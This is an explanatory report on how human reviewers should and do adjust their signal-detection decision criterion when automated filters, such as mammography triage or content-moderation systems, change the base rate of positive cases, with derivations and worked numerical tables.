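# How human reviewers adjust their decision criterion when an automated filter changes the share of positive cases

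## Filtered queues and the reviewer's decision criterion

Organisations that sort large numbers of cases, such as mammograms, social media posts or scanned luggage, often have software check each case first. This software, called a filter, settles some cases and passes the rest to a human reviewer. The cases it passes on form the filtered queue. The reviewer decides whether each case is positive, meaning that it actually contains what the reviewer is looking for, such as a cancer, a weapon or a breach of the rules. The share of positive cases among all the cases a reviewer sees is called the base rate, or prevalence.

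Reviewers seldom have conclusive evidence. A shadow on an X-ray may be a tumour or harmless tissue, and the radiologist must decide how much suspicion is enough to call the image positive. That threshold is the reviewer's criterion. The right criterion depends partly on the base rate, because a faint shadow is more likely to be a tumour when tumours are common in the queue than when they are rare. A filter that changes the base rate therefore gives the reviewer a reason to move the criterion. Psychologists were studying how far people actually move it long before software began to choose the cases.

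### Three kinds of filter

Some filters clear the cases that look negative, which raises the base rate in the queue. Breast screening suits this design because radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026) tried such a filter in Spain on the exams of 31,301 women. Exams that the AI system classified as low risk counted as normal without human reading, and radiologists read the others twice with AI support. The standard procedure, double reading of every exam, ran in parallel for comparison.

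The filter cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, as Allegretto notes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, against 6.3 for the standard procedure. All 7.3 were in the roughly 364 exams per 1,000 that radiologists still read, so their queue held about 20 detected cancers per 1,000 exams, nearly three times the rate among all the women screened. The radiologists also recalled more women for further tests, but they had the AI system's advice as well as a new mix of cases, and the trial cannot separate the two influences.

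Other filters act on apparent positives without a reviewer, which lowers the base rate among the remaining cases. In content moderation, an early large example, Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described automated decisions in areas where a post was "highly likely to be violating" the platform's rules. By 2023 its parent company, Meta, was removing millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically, according to *How technology detects violations* (2023). Meta's *How review teams work* explains that human reviewers receive what the technology misses or cannot settle. Because the software removes flagrant violations before reviewers see them, the posts left over contain a smaller share of violations than they would without the automation.

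A filter can also decide the clear cases at both ends and leave the uncertain ones to people. Meta moved in this direction in 2025. It kept its automatic removals and added large language models (AI systems trained on text) that take posts out of the review queue when the company is "highly confident" that they break no rule, according to a company report quoted in Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Later that year, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* described a plan to concentrate human reviewers on the "most sensitive and difficult" areas. Meta's system only partly fits this type, because it also ranks posts for review by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of violation, so the front of the queue may be richer in violations than the rest.

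Invented numbers make the effect on the base rate easier to see. Suppose that 10,000 cases come in and 100 of them are positive.

| What the filter settles by itself | Cases left for people | Positives among them | Base rate in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 6,000 likely negatives, 5 of them actually positive | 4,000 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 70 likely positives, 60 of them actually positive | 9,930 | 40 | 0.4% |
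| Both groups | 3,930 | 35 | 0.9% |

In the last row, the two effects nearly cancel. Slightly different cutoffs would push the base rate above or below its starting value, so a reviewer who knows only that "the easy cases are gone" cannot tell whether the base rate has risen or fallen.

### How deferral algorithms skew a queue

Computer scientists use the term "learning to defer" for filters that leave the uncertain cases to people. A model classifies the cases that meet some standard of confidence, and a human expert decides the rest. The designer chooses the coverage, which is the share of cases that the model decides alone. At a coverage of 0.9, people get about 10% of the cases.

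In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined which cases end up in that 10% under three strategies. Selective Prediction defers a case when the model's highest predicted probability is low. Compare Confidence trains a second model to predict human error and weighs the classifier's confidence against that prediction. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral score together. The researchers suspected that all three would favour one class, because a model can be more confident about some classes than others.

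Their first test used chest X-rays, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the positive class. The smaller class, presumably pneumothorax, made up 3.21% of the training images. At a coverage of 0.9, where each strategy deferred a tenth of all X-rays, Realizable Surrogate deferred 38.1% of the smaller class, Compare Confidence 46% and Selective Prediction 48.3%. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, that class rose from 3.21% of all cases to between 12% and 16% of the queue, a four- to fivefold increase in the base rate. The common class still filled most of the queue.

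For three other datasets the researchers created the imbalance themselves. They cut back one class in the training data, retrained the model and measured that class's share of the deferred set, again at a coverage of 0.9. On a collection of about 25,000 tweets, sorted into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither, making the class scarce in training raised its share of the deferred set from 47.2% to 92.5% under Realizable Surrogate, from 47.4% to 91.9% under Selective Prediction and from 50.2% to 89.8% under Compare Confidence. The paper's label for the manipulated class is "majority", which is confusing because the cuts made that class scarce in training.

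The effect varied with the dataset and the strategy. For galaxy images with two classes, the manipulated class's share of the deferred set rose from about half to about 90% under two strategies, but only from 45.9% to 67.4% under Compare Confidence. For everyday photographs with ten classes, it rose from around 6% to around 30% under all three strategies.

Removing most of a class from the training data is a drastic intervention, and the classifiers were modest, with accuracies between 82% and 92% on those three datasets when they decided every case. The sizes of these shifts therefore can't be used to predict the effect of any commercial filter. The X-ray result, however, required no such intervention, and positives are normally rare in screening. Pesenti and colleagues also tested people on skewed queues and found that the skew affected accuracy.

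### The signal detection model

A reviewer's error count depends both on how well the reviewer can tell positives from negatives and on how readily the reviewer calls a case positive. Describing how a reviewer responds to a new base rate requires separating the two, and signal detection theory is the standard way to do so. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, such as whether a listener had heard a faint tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list medical diagnosis, industrial inspection and the search for relevant documents among its later uses.

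They also recount a case from radiology that shows the need for it. In 1949 Garland, president of the Radiological Society of North America, pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was a disturbing puzzle until researchers found that part of the difference came from the radiologists' criteria. Two radiologists can be equally good at telling positive images from negative ones and still disagree if one needs more evidence before calling an image positive.

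In the model, each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence, a single number on a scale from "looks negative" to "looks positive". The number may be a visible score, such as the total on a diagnostic checklist, or a private impression of how suspicious an image looks. Positive cases give more evidence on average, but the amount varies from case to case. The result is two bell-shaped distributions, one for negatives and one for positives, that overlap. The reviewer places a cutoff on the scale and calls every case above it positive. Four outcomes are possible:

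- a hit, when the reviewer calls a positive case positive;
- a miss, when the reviewer calls a positive case negative;
- a false alarm, when the reviewer calls a negative case positive;
- a correct rejection, when the reviewer calls a negative case negative.

The hit rate H is the share of positive cases that the reviewer calls positive, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of negative cases that the reviewer calls positive. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F describe the reviewer's performance completely.

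The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two distributions, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the evidence does not help the reviewer tell positive cases from negative ones, and the distributions overlap less as d′ increases. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", a word that medical papers use for the hit rate. The criterion c is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the two peaks, also in standard deviations. At c = 0 the reviewer favours neither answer. A positive c means that the reviewer requires more evidence to call a case positive, and a negative c means less.

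Both measures follow from the two observed rates. Write z(p) for the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the curve to its left, so that z(0.5) = 0. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The same cutoff has a second description, β. It is the height of the positive distribution at the cutoff divided by the height of the negative distribution there, or in other words how many times likelier that exact amount of evidence is from a positive case than from a negative one. Its logarithm is

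ln β = [z(F)² − z(H)²] / 2 = c × d′

The last step holds because the difference of two squares factors into a sum and a difference, which are the quantities in the formulas for c and d′. The result also shows that β can change while c stays the same. If the cases become harder, d′ shrinks and β moves towards 1, even if the reviewer keeps the cutoff at the same distance from the midpoint.

For example, a reviewer of unfiltered cases might have d′ = 2 and c = 0.34. With the midpoint at zero, the negatives are normally distributed around −1 and the positives around +1. The cutoff is 0.66 standard deviations below the average positive, so the hit rate is about 0.745. It is 1.34 standard deviations above the average negative, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.09. Since ln β = 0.34 × 2 = 0.68, β is about 1.97, which means a positive case is about twice as likely as a negative one to produce evidence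 exactly at the cutoff.

Applied to the 10,000 cases above, with their 100 positives, these rates mean about 75 hits, 25 misses, 890 false alarms and 9,010 correct rejections. Some twelve in thirteen of the reviewer's positive calls are wrong. This may still be a sensible way to work if a miss costs far more than a false alarm. Moving the cutoff while d′ stays at 2 trades one kind of error for the other:

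| Criterion c | β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.37 | 0.933 | 0.309 |
| 0.34 | 1.97 | 0.745 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 7.39 | 0.500 | 0.023 |

None of these formulas includes the base rate. If a filter made positives more common and changed nothing else, a reviewer who kept the same cutoff would have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as before. A rise in both rates, or a fall in both, indicates that the criterion has moved.

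That reading assumes that the evidence is normally distributed in both classes, with the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the assumption of equal standard deviations as particularly suspect for some tasks. Experimenters need graded confidence ratings to test it, because yes-or-no answers are not enough. If the standard deviations differ, the computed d′ changes as the criterion moves, so researchers can mistake a change in criterion for a change in the ability to tell the classes apart.

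Rare positives also make d′ and c harder to estimate. A reviewer who has caught all 15 positives they have seen has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. One remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of positive and negative cases, before calculating the rates. The hit rate then becomes 15.5/16, or about 0.97. With so few positives, the choice of correction can noticeably change the estimates of d′ and c.

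### Two meanings of "conservative"

Writers on decision criteria use the word "conservative" in two ways. Stanislaw and Todorov, like most writers on signal detection, use it for a high criterion, which yields few positive calls, and call the opposite "liberal". Researchers who study how people respond to changed odds also use "conservative" for a shift that is in the right direction but too small.

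The two meanings can conflict for a single reviewer. Suppose positives become more common and the best criterion falls from 0.34 to −0.10, but the reviewer's criterion falls only to 0.20. The reviewer now calls more cases positive than before, so the criterion is more liberal in the first sense, but the adjustment is conservative in the second because it is too small.

To avoid this ambiguity, this report calls a criterion strict if it gives few positive calls and lenient if it gives many. An under-shift is a change in the right direction that is smaller than the best one. The reviewer in the example became more lenient but under-shifted, moving 0.14 standard deviations when the best shift for the new queue was 0.44.

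## Where the best criterion lies after filtering

In the last example, the best criterion fell from 0.34 to −0.10 when positives became more common. Both figures come from a formula that combines the base rate with how serious each kind of error is. The formula represents a filter as a single number, so the best shift is easy to calculate for any filter whose pass rates are known.

### The best cutoff for a given queue

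The cost of a false alarm is the difference in value between a correct rejection and a false alarm. The cost of a miss is the difference in value between a hit and a miss. Both costs can be in any shared unit, such as money or harm, because only their ratio matters.

Suppose that a case gives the reviewer an amount of evidence x. On average, a positive call costs the probability that the case is negative times the cost of a false alarm. A negative call costs the probability that the case is positive times the cost of a miss. The positive call is therefore cheaper when

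P(positive | x) / P(negative | x) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

If a miss costs as much as 50 false alarms, the odds must exceed 1 to 50, which is a probability of about 2%. This threshold depends on the costs alone. The base rate matters because the reviewer has to turn the evidence into a probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are the odds before anyone looked at it, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Here p is the base rate. Putting this into the inequality gives the best cutoff:

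β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

c = ln β / d′

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the rule by the same steps but measures the criterion from the average negative case, which adds d′/2 to its value. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, credit the formula for β to a 1954 paper by Tanner and Swets and take the link between β, c and d′ from Macmillan and Creelman's textbook on detection theory.

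The best cutoff is also the point where the two bell curves of the signal detection model cross, after each is scaled by how common its class is and how harmful an error on that class is. When positives become more common, their curve grows taller and the crossing point moves towards the negatives. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* uses the same method, with rewards in place of harms, as a benchmark for the choices of laboratory animals.

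The rule for β holds whatever the shape of the two distributions. The conversion to c needs normal distributions with equal standard deviations, and Wixted (2026) points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that real data often depart from that model. According to Norton, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, the standard analysis behind both formulas also assumes that the observer knows the two distributions, the base rate and the payoffs. A reviewer who has just started work on a filtered queue may know none of these well.

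For unfiltered cases with a base rate of 1%, the odds against a positive are 99 to 1. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, β = 99/50 = 1.98 and ln β = 0.68. With d′ = 2, the best criterion is 0.34, the value used in the earlier examples. The rarity of positives alone would put the criterion at 2.30, but the greater harm of a miss lowers it by 1.96. Landy describes airport baggage screeners and radiologists as facing this conflict, since their targets are rare and misses can be disastrous.

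### The filter's likelihood ratio

A filter passes some share of the positives and some share of the negatives. Dividing the first share by the second gives the filter's likelihood ratio, L. Bayes' rule applies to the filter's decision just as it applies to the reviewer's evidence:

odds of a positive in the queue = L × odds of a positive before filtering

Since β is proportional to the odds against a positive, the filter divides the best β by L. On the logarithmic scale this becomes a subtraction, and the best criterion moves by

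change in c = −ln L / d′

If L is above 1, the queue has a higher share of positives than the incoming cases, and the reviewer should require less evidence to call a case positive. If L is below 1, the reviewer should require more. A filter that passes equal shares of both classes has L = 1, so it shortens the queue but leaves the best criterion unchanged.

The mild filter in the earlier table, which left 4,000 cases for people, passed 95% of the positives and about 39% of the negatives, so L = 2.4 and ln L = 0.88. At d′ = 2, the best shift is 0.44, as in the earlier example.

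An organisation that doesn't know the filter's pass rates can still find L by dividing the odds of a positive case in the queue by the odds among all incoming cases. In the Spanish mammography trial, L was about 2.8 counting only detected cancers, which would mean a shift of −0.51 at d′ = 2. For the deferral strategies tested on chest X-rays, L was between about 4 and 6, again assuming that the test and training images had the same mix, which would mean shifts of −0.7 to −0.9 at the same d′.

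All these figures assume that, within the positive cases and within the negative cases, the filter's decision to pass or settle a case is unrelated to the evidence the reviewer gets from it. If so, the filter changes how many cases of each class reach the reviewer but does not change either bell curve or d′. A filter that checks a sender's account history while the reviewer reads the message might come close to meeting this assumption. Software that examines the same image as the radiologist probably does not meet it, and the simple formula can then be badly wrong.

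### A filter that raises the base rate

The main example uses a stronger filter, which clears likely negatives and passes 95% of the positives and 10% of the negatives to the reviewer. If 100 of 10,000 cases are positive, the reviewer receives 95 positives and 990 negatives. The base rate in the queue is then 95/1,085, or about 8.8%.

The filter's likelihood ratio, L, is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, so ln L = 2.25. With d′ = 2 and a miss still as bad as 50 false alarms, β falls from 1.98 to 0.21 and the best criterion falls from 0.34 to −0.78. Before filtering, a case at the midpoint, where the evidence favours neither class, has a 1% chance of being positive. This is below the 2% threshold, so the reviewer should call it negative. In the filtered queue, a case with the same evidence has an 8.8% chance of being positive, so the reviewer should call it positive.

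The table gives the expected errors per 1,000 queued cases for a reviewer who makes only part of this shift or goes beyond it. It weights each error relative to a false alarm, which counts as 1.

| Part of the best shift made | Criterion c | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 22.3 | 82 | 1,200 |
| One quarter | 0.06 | 15.2 | 132 | 890 |
| Half | −0.22 | 9.7 | 199 | 685 |
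| Three quarters | −0.50 | 5.8 | 282 | 575 |
| All | −0.78 | 3.3 | 378 | 540 |
| One and a half times | −1.35 | 0.8 | 580 | 620 |

A reviewer who does not move the criterion incurs more than twice the lowest possible loss. Moving halfway to the best criterion removes nearly four fifths of the excess. The first quarter of the shift reduces the loss by about 310 units, and the last quarter by only about 30.

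The cost curve is flat near its minimum because making the best criterion slightly more lenient adds false alarms that cost almost exactly as much as the misses it prevents. Further away, the two no longer balance, and the excess cost grows roughly with the square of the distance. In this example, the excess is 32 units at 0.28 standard deviations from the best criterion, 144 at 0.56 and 658 at 1.13, so each doubling of the distance makes it about four and a half times as large.

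Lynn and Barrett also found in simulations that the payoff changed little near the best criterion. They gave a simulated observer with d′ = 2 equal numbers of targets and non-targets and penalized false alarms more than misses, which made the best criterion 0.4. An observer who kept the criterion at zero earned 7.1 points out of a possible 7.5. When targets were also less common, the best criterion rose to 0.8, and an observer who used a criterion of 0.4 earned 7.7 points out of a possible 8.0.

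The effect of leaving the criterion unadjusted therefore depends on the strength of the filter. With the mild filter, whose best shift was 0.44, a reviewer who ignored the filter completely would raise the expected loss only about 15% above its minimum, so a modest under-shift may not be worth much effort to correct. With the stronger filter, ignoring it would raise the expected loss about 120% above the minimum.

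The percentage of correct decisions would mislead a manager here. A reviewer who keeps the old criterion is right on about 90% of the cases in the queue, while a reviewer at the best criterion is right on only about 62%. Most of the second reviewer's errors are false alarms, which do little harm. This reviewer calls about 460 of every 1,000 cases positive, and more than four fifths of those calls are false alarms. Lynn and Barrett found a milder version of this conflict when they penalized the two errors unequally. The criterion that earned the most points had an accuracy of 82%, while a neutral criterion reached 84%.

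The reviewer never sees the five positives that the filter cleared, so they add 250 units of cost for every 10,000 incoming cases wherever the reviewer sets the criterion. This cost matters when an organisation decides whether to use the filter, but it does not affect the best criterion for the cases that remain.

### A filter that lowers the base rate

Now suppose that 10% of the incoming cases are positive and that the filter acts on apparent positives by itself, as some moderation systems do. It passes 20% of the positives and 99% of the negatives to the reviewer. Out of 10,000 cases, the reviewer gets 200 positives and 8,910 negatives, a base rate of about 2.2%.

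Here L = 0.20/0.99 = 0.20, so ln L = −1.60. At d′ = 2, the best criterion rises by 0.80. If a miss is again as bad as 50 false alarms, the criterion moves from −0.86 to −0.06.

A reviewer who keeps the old criterion after filtering makes too many false alarms. Per 1,000 cases in the queue, the old criterion produces about 434 false alarms and 0.7 misses, for a total loss of about 470 units. The best criterion produces about 169 false alarms and 3.2 misses, for a loss of about 330 units. Moving halfway from the old criterion to the best one reduces the loss to about 365 units.

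The stricter criterion lowers the hit rate from about 97% to 85%, but this drop does not necessarily mean the reviewer is performing worse. Before filtering, the reviewer's many false alarms came with many hits. Few positives are now left to find, so each extra hit comes with about five times as many false alarms as it did at the same cutoff before filtering.

### Weaker evidence requires a larger shift

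Because d′ is in the denominator, a reviewer with poorer evidence has to move the criterion further. The required change in ln β is the same for everyone who works on the queue, but each reviewer needs a different change in c to achieve it. For the filter with L = 9.5 and the same costs as before:

| d′ | Best c before filtering | Best c in the queue | Shift | Positive calls per 1,000 cases in the queue |
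|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | −0.52 | −0.75 | 235 |
| 2 | 0.34 | −0.78 | −1.13 | 460 |
| 1 | 0.68 | −1.57 | −2.25 | 870 |

At d′ = 3, the evidence is usually strong enough to decide the case, and the base rate matters little. At d′ = 1, the evidence is so weak that it rarely lowers a case's chance of being positive below 2%, so the reviewer should call nearly nine in ten cases positive. The organisation might then reasonably ask whether the review is worth its cost.

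Lynn and Barrett plot the best c against d′ as a "line of optimal response". In two of their simulated settings, both with β = 4.0, the best c was 0.7 at d′ = 2.0 and 1.2 at d′ = 1.1. In their experiment on judging emotion in faces, 75 participants worked with a low base rate of targets. As expected, those with a lower d′ tended to use a stricter criterion (a correlation of −0.48), and those who came closer to the line earned more points. Some researchers have attributed such correlations to measurement artefacts, and the correlation alone can't rule this out, since c and d′ are calculated from the same hit and false-alarm rates. Still, it suggests caution in judging reviewers by c alone, because an unusually lenient reviewer in an enriched queue may be responding sensibly to weak evidence.

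The table also matters for queue design. If two reviewers share a queue and have the same costs but have d′ values of 1 and 3, a single instruction such as "lower your cutoff by one standard deviation" would suit neither.

### Changes in cost

A new filter may change the costs as well as the base rate. In the logarithm of β, the two effects add:

change in ln β = −ln L − change in ln(cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm)

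In the main example, suppose that a positive call led only to a second look at the case before the filter was introduced, but now leads directly to an invasive test. False alarms then do more harm, so a miss is as bad as fewer of them. If that number falls from 50 to about 5.3, which is 50 divided by the filter's likelihood ratio of 9.5, the change cancels the effect of the higher share of positives, and the best criterion stays at 0.34. If it falls to 2, the best criterion rises to 0.83, and the reviewer should be stricter than before the filter, even though positives are nearly nine times as common.

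An increase in the harm caused by each miss can also offset a fall in the base rate. When a filter removes the obvious violations, the few that remain may be more harmful than average, perhaps because their authors took care to hide them. In the second example, the old criterion would remain the best if the harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm became about five times as large. If the remaining violations were minor, a miss would do less harm and the criterion would have to rise by more than 0.80.

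We therefore cannot tell from the base rate alone whether a reviewer has adjusted their criterion correctly. A radiologist who becomes no more lenient in an enriched queue may have overlooked the new base rate, or may have noticed that follow-up clinics are full. Experiments can separate these explanations by fixing the payoffs. Even then, people may not combine base rates and payoffs as the formula does. Landy cites an experiment by Locke and colleagues (2020) in which the two effects did not simply add.

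### The share of the optimal shift

Experiments use different base rates and tasks of different difficulty, so a raw change in c means little when comparing them. A more useful measure is the share of the optimal shift. It divides the observed change in ln β by the change that the new base rate requires:

share = (ln β after − ln β before) / (−ln L)

In an experiment without a filter, L is the new odds of a positive divided by the old odds. A share of 0 means the reviewer did not move the criterion, and a share of 1 means the reviewer moved it exactly as far as they should have. Values between 0 and 1 are under-shifts, values above 1 are over-shifts, and a negative value means the criterion moved the wrong way.

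The reviewer in the main example starts with a hit rate of 0.745 and a false-alarm rate of 0.090. In the filtered queue, these rise to 0.889 and 0.218. The observed ln β falls from 0.68 to −0.44, a change of −1.13. The filter calls for a change of −2.25, so the reviewer made about half of the required shift, a share of 0.5. The under-shifting reviewer described earlier, who moved by 0.14 instead of 0.44, has a share of about 0.3.

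A researcher can use this measure without knowing how the reviewer weighs misses against false alarms. As long as that weighting stays the same, its term in ln β is the same before and after the change and cancels out of the difference. This helps in medicine and moderation, where nobody can say exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

For the same reason, the share doesn't show whether the reviewer's starting criterion was correct. A reviewer who starts at c = 1.34, one standard deviation too strict, and moves by the full 1.13 has a share of 1 but ends at 0.22. In the enriched queue of the main example, that criterion produces a loss of about 1,050 units per 1,000 cases, almost twice the minimum. A reviewer who starts at the correct criterion and makes only half the shift has a much smaller loss.

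A change in d′ can also distort the share, because it changes β even when c stays the same. If d′ drops from 2 to 1.5 while c stays at 0.34, ln β falls from 0.68 to 0.51. With the main example's filter, that fall would count as 8% of the optimal shift. Checking d′ before and after the change can reveal this distortion. When L is close to 1, the share's denominator is so small that ordinary sampling error can produce almost any value.

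In experiments, people tend to move the criterion in the right direction but not far enough, as Landy reports, so the share typically lies between 0 and 1. Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019) likewise describe a bias towards the neutral criterion in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*. Part of the shortfall could come from the model used to measure it. Landy mentions a proposal by Maloney and Thomas (1991) that people's criteria may be optimal for evidence with a non-normal distribution, such as the Laplace, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal curve. A researcher who assumed normal distributions would then record an under-shift where there was none.

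## When the filter and the reviewer use the same evidence

A triage program and a radiologist often look at the same mammogram. If the program passes the image on to the radiologist because of an irregular bright patch, the radiologist will see that patch too. The independent-filter formula from the previous section then counts the patch twice, once in the queue's higher base rate and once in the radiologist's own evidence. To avoid this, the reviewer has to know how much the filter's decision adds to what the image already shows.

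### The general rule

Applying Bayes' rule to both the reviewer's evidence x and the filter's decision gives

odds of a positive, given x and a pass = odds before filtering × likelihood ratio of x × P(pass | x, positive) / P(pass | x, negative)

This general form and the worked figures below are this report's own derivation. The last factor compares the shares of positives and negatives that the filter passes, among cases that look the same to the reviewer. If the filter passes a larger share of those positives than of those negatives, a pass is new evidence, and the reviewer should call the case positive at a lower x. If the shares are equal, the factor is 1 and a pass adds no evidence. The costs affect the decision as before.

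When the filter's decision is unrelated to x within each class, the last factor equals the filter's likelihood ratio L for every x, and the rule reduces to the independent-filter formula. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) work out this case for an alarm with a yes-or-no signal in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. In their example, the person and the alarm both have a d′ of 1. The person's best cutoff is −0.69 without the alarm, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 when there is no alert. A filter works like this alarm, except that the reviewer sees only the cases it flags.

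Meyer and Kuchar list the correlation between the person's information and the alarm's as one factor in their joint performance, but they set it to zero in their calculations. An older model by Robinson and Sorkin (1985) needs the same assumption. According to Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, this older model has become the usual account of how people use yes-or-no aids. When misses and false alarms are equally bad, the model sets β to the odds against a positive given the aid's answer. This is correct only if the answer does not change the person's evidence distributions for positive and negative cases.

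### A filter that cuts on the reviewer's own evidence

At the opposite extreme, the filter measures the same x as the reviewer and discards every case below the midpoint. Suppose again that d′ = 2, that 1% of the incoming cases are positive and that a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, so the best cutoff before filtering is 0.34. The filter passes 84.1% of the positives and 15.9% of the negatives. Out of 10,000 cases, the reviewer receives 84 positives and 1,571 negatives, so the base rate rises from 1% to about 5.1%.

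The best cutoff is still 0.34. Among all incoming cases with exactly that much evidence, about one in 51 is positive. The filter passes every one of them, so the proportion in the queue is the same. The base rate rose because the filter removed cases below the midpoint, which doesn't change the probability that a case above it is positive.

The rule for β from the previous section still holds if applied to the distributions in the queue. The filter has cut the lower end off both bell curves but removed far more of the negative one, so the likelihood ratio within the queue is 5.3 times lower than before at every remaining x. This exactly offsets the 5.3-fold rise in the odds of a positive.

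A reviewer who applied the independent-filter formula would lower the cutoff by 0.83, to −0.49. Every case in the queue has evidence above that cutoff, so this reviewer would call all 1,655 cases positive, and the organisation would be paying for a review that never changed an outcome. The expected loss would be 1,571 units, compared with about 1,370 at the correct cutoff.

The same reasoning applies to any filter that decides from x alone, including one that settles the clear cases at both ends. It also limits where such a filter can usefully cut. A cut below 0.34 saves work without changing any final decision, because it removes only cases that the reviewer would have called negative anyway. A cut above 0.34 leaves a queue in which the reviewer should call every case positive.

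### An apparent shift without any change in behaviour

The reviewer keeps the cutoff at 0.34 and treats every case as before, but someone who does not know how the filter works would see different hit and false-alarm rates in the queue. Of all positives, 74.5% lie above the cutoff and 84.1% reached the queue, so the hit rate there is about 0.885. For negatives, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 0.090 divided by 0.159, or about 0.57.

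The standard formulas turn these rates into a d′ of about 1.03 and a c of about −0.69, compared with 2 and 0.34 before filtering. The change makes the reviewer look much worse at telling positives from negatives, and more lenient by a full unit, because the formulas assume two complete bell curves and the queue contains only the upper parts. The apparent loss of skill comes from the missing easy negatives.

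The share of the optimal shift is just as misleading here, because the reviewer made no adjustment and needed none. The measured ln β falls by 1.39, from 0.68 to −0.71, and the new base rate seems to require a fall of 1.67. The share is therefore 0.83, which a researcher would probably report as a good but slightly insufficient adjustment.

A filter that removes apparent positives creates the opposite illusion, making the reviewer look stricter. Suppose it removes every case with x above 1, which takes half of the positives and about 2% of the negatives. If the reviewer keeps the criterion at 0.34, the hit rate falls from 0.745 to 0.49 and the measured c rises from 0.34 to 0.75. A manager might conclude that the reviewer had become careless or too strict, but the hit rate fell because the filter removed the positives that were easiest to detect.

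### Partial overlap

Real filters and reviewers usually fall between the two extremes, sharing some evidence while each has some of its own. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the information available to a person and to an automated classifier as imperfectly correlated, since one source would otherwise be redundant. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, had already modelled an operator and an automatic alarm as watching "partially correlated noisy channels".

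The filter and the reviewer are not necessarily independent just because neither sees the other's output. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) links conditional independence, meaning independence once the true class is known, to an idealised setting in which neither side has access to the other's output. Even without that access, the same blurred image can mislead both.

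The normal model can describe partial overlap with one extra number, the correlation r between the filter's evidence and the reviewer's evidence within each class. Among cases that look identical to the reviewer, the filter can still separate positives from negatives with a d′ of

(d′ of the filter − r × d′ of the reviewer) / √(1 − r²)

If the filter and the reviewer both have a d′ of 2, this remaining d′ is 2 at r = 0, 1.15 at r = 0.5 and 0.67 at r = 0.8, and it approaches zero as r approaches 1. A weak filter can become redundant at a much lower correlation. At r = 0.5, a filter with a d′ of 1 adds nothing for a reviewer with a d′ of 2, because its evidence is a noisier version of the reviewer's.

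The table uses the earlier example, in which the filter has a d′ of 2 and discards every case below the midpoint of its own evidence, so the queue's base rate is 5.1% in every row. The last two columns show the values the standard formulas would give for a reviewer whose criterion stays at 0.34.

| Correlation r | Best cutoff in the queue | Best shift | Measured d′ without any shift | Measured c without any shift |
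|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.49 | −0.83 | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | −0.16 | −0.50 | 1.49 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | −0.24 | 1.22 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0 | 1.03 | −0.69 |

As the correlation between the filter's evidence and the reviewer's rises, the reviewer has less reason to change the cutoff, but a reviewer who keeps the same cutoff appears to have changed it more. At r = 0.5, the recommended and apparent changes are almost equal. The reviewer should lower the cutoff by 0.50, and one who keeps it the same appears to have lowered it by 0.44.

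With partial overlap, how much a pass raises the odds of a positive also depends on the reviewer's own evidence. At r = 0.5, a pass multiplies the odds by about 4 when that evidence is at −1, by 2.5 at the midpoint and by 1.3 at +2. A case that looks highly suspicious to the reviewer would probably have passed the filter whether it was positive or not, while one that looks harmless must have passed because of something else. An independent filter would multiply the odds by 5.3 at all three points.

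The correlation can also be negative, for instance if a designer builds a filter to detect what people overlook. A pass is then stronger evidence than the independent formula accounts for, and at r = −0.5 the best shift in the example grows to about −1.1. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that AI advice helps an expert most reliably when it is informative about the expert's errors instead of repeating them.

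### How much overlap to expect

*The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997) provides the most direct experimental evidence in signal detection terms. People did a tracking task while they and an automatic alarm monitored a system for abnormal states. The information available to the person and the alarm was independent, partly independent or dependent. The more dependent it was, the worse the person and the alarm together detected abnormal states. Elvers and Elrif thought the more dependent conditions were probably closer to real life.

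Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, showed theoretically that an ideal group of detectors performs worse as their observations become more correlated. Two detectors that each have a d′ of 2 and pool their full evidence can reach a combined d′ of 2.83 if they are independent, 2.31 if r = 0.5, and only 2 if they are perfectly correlated.

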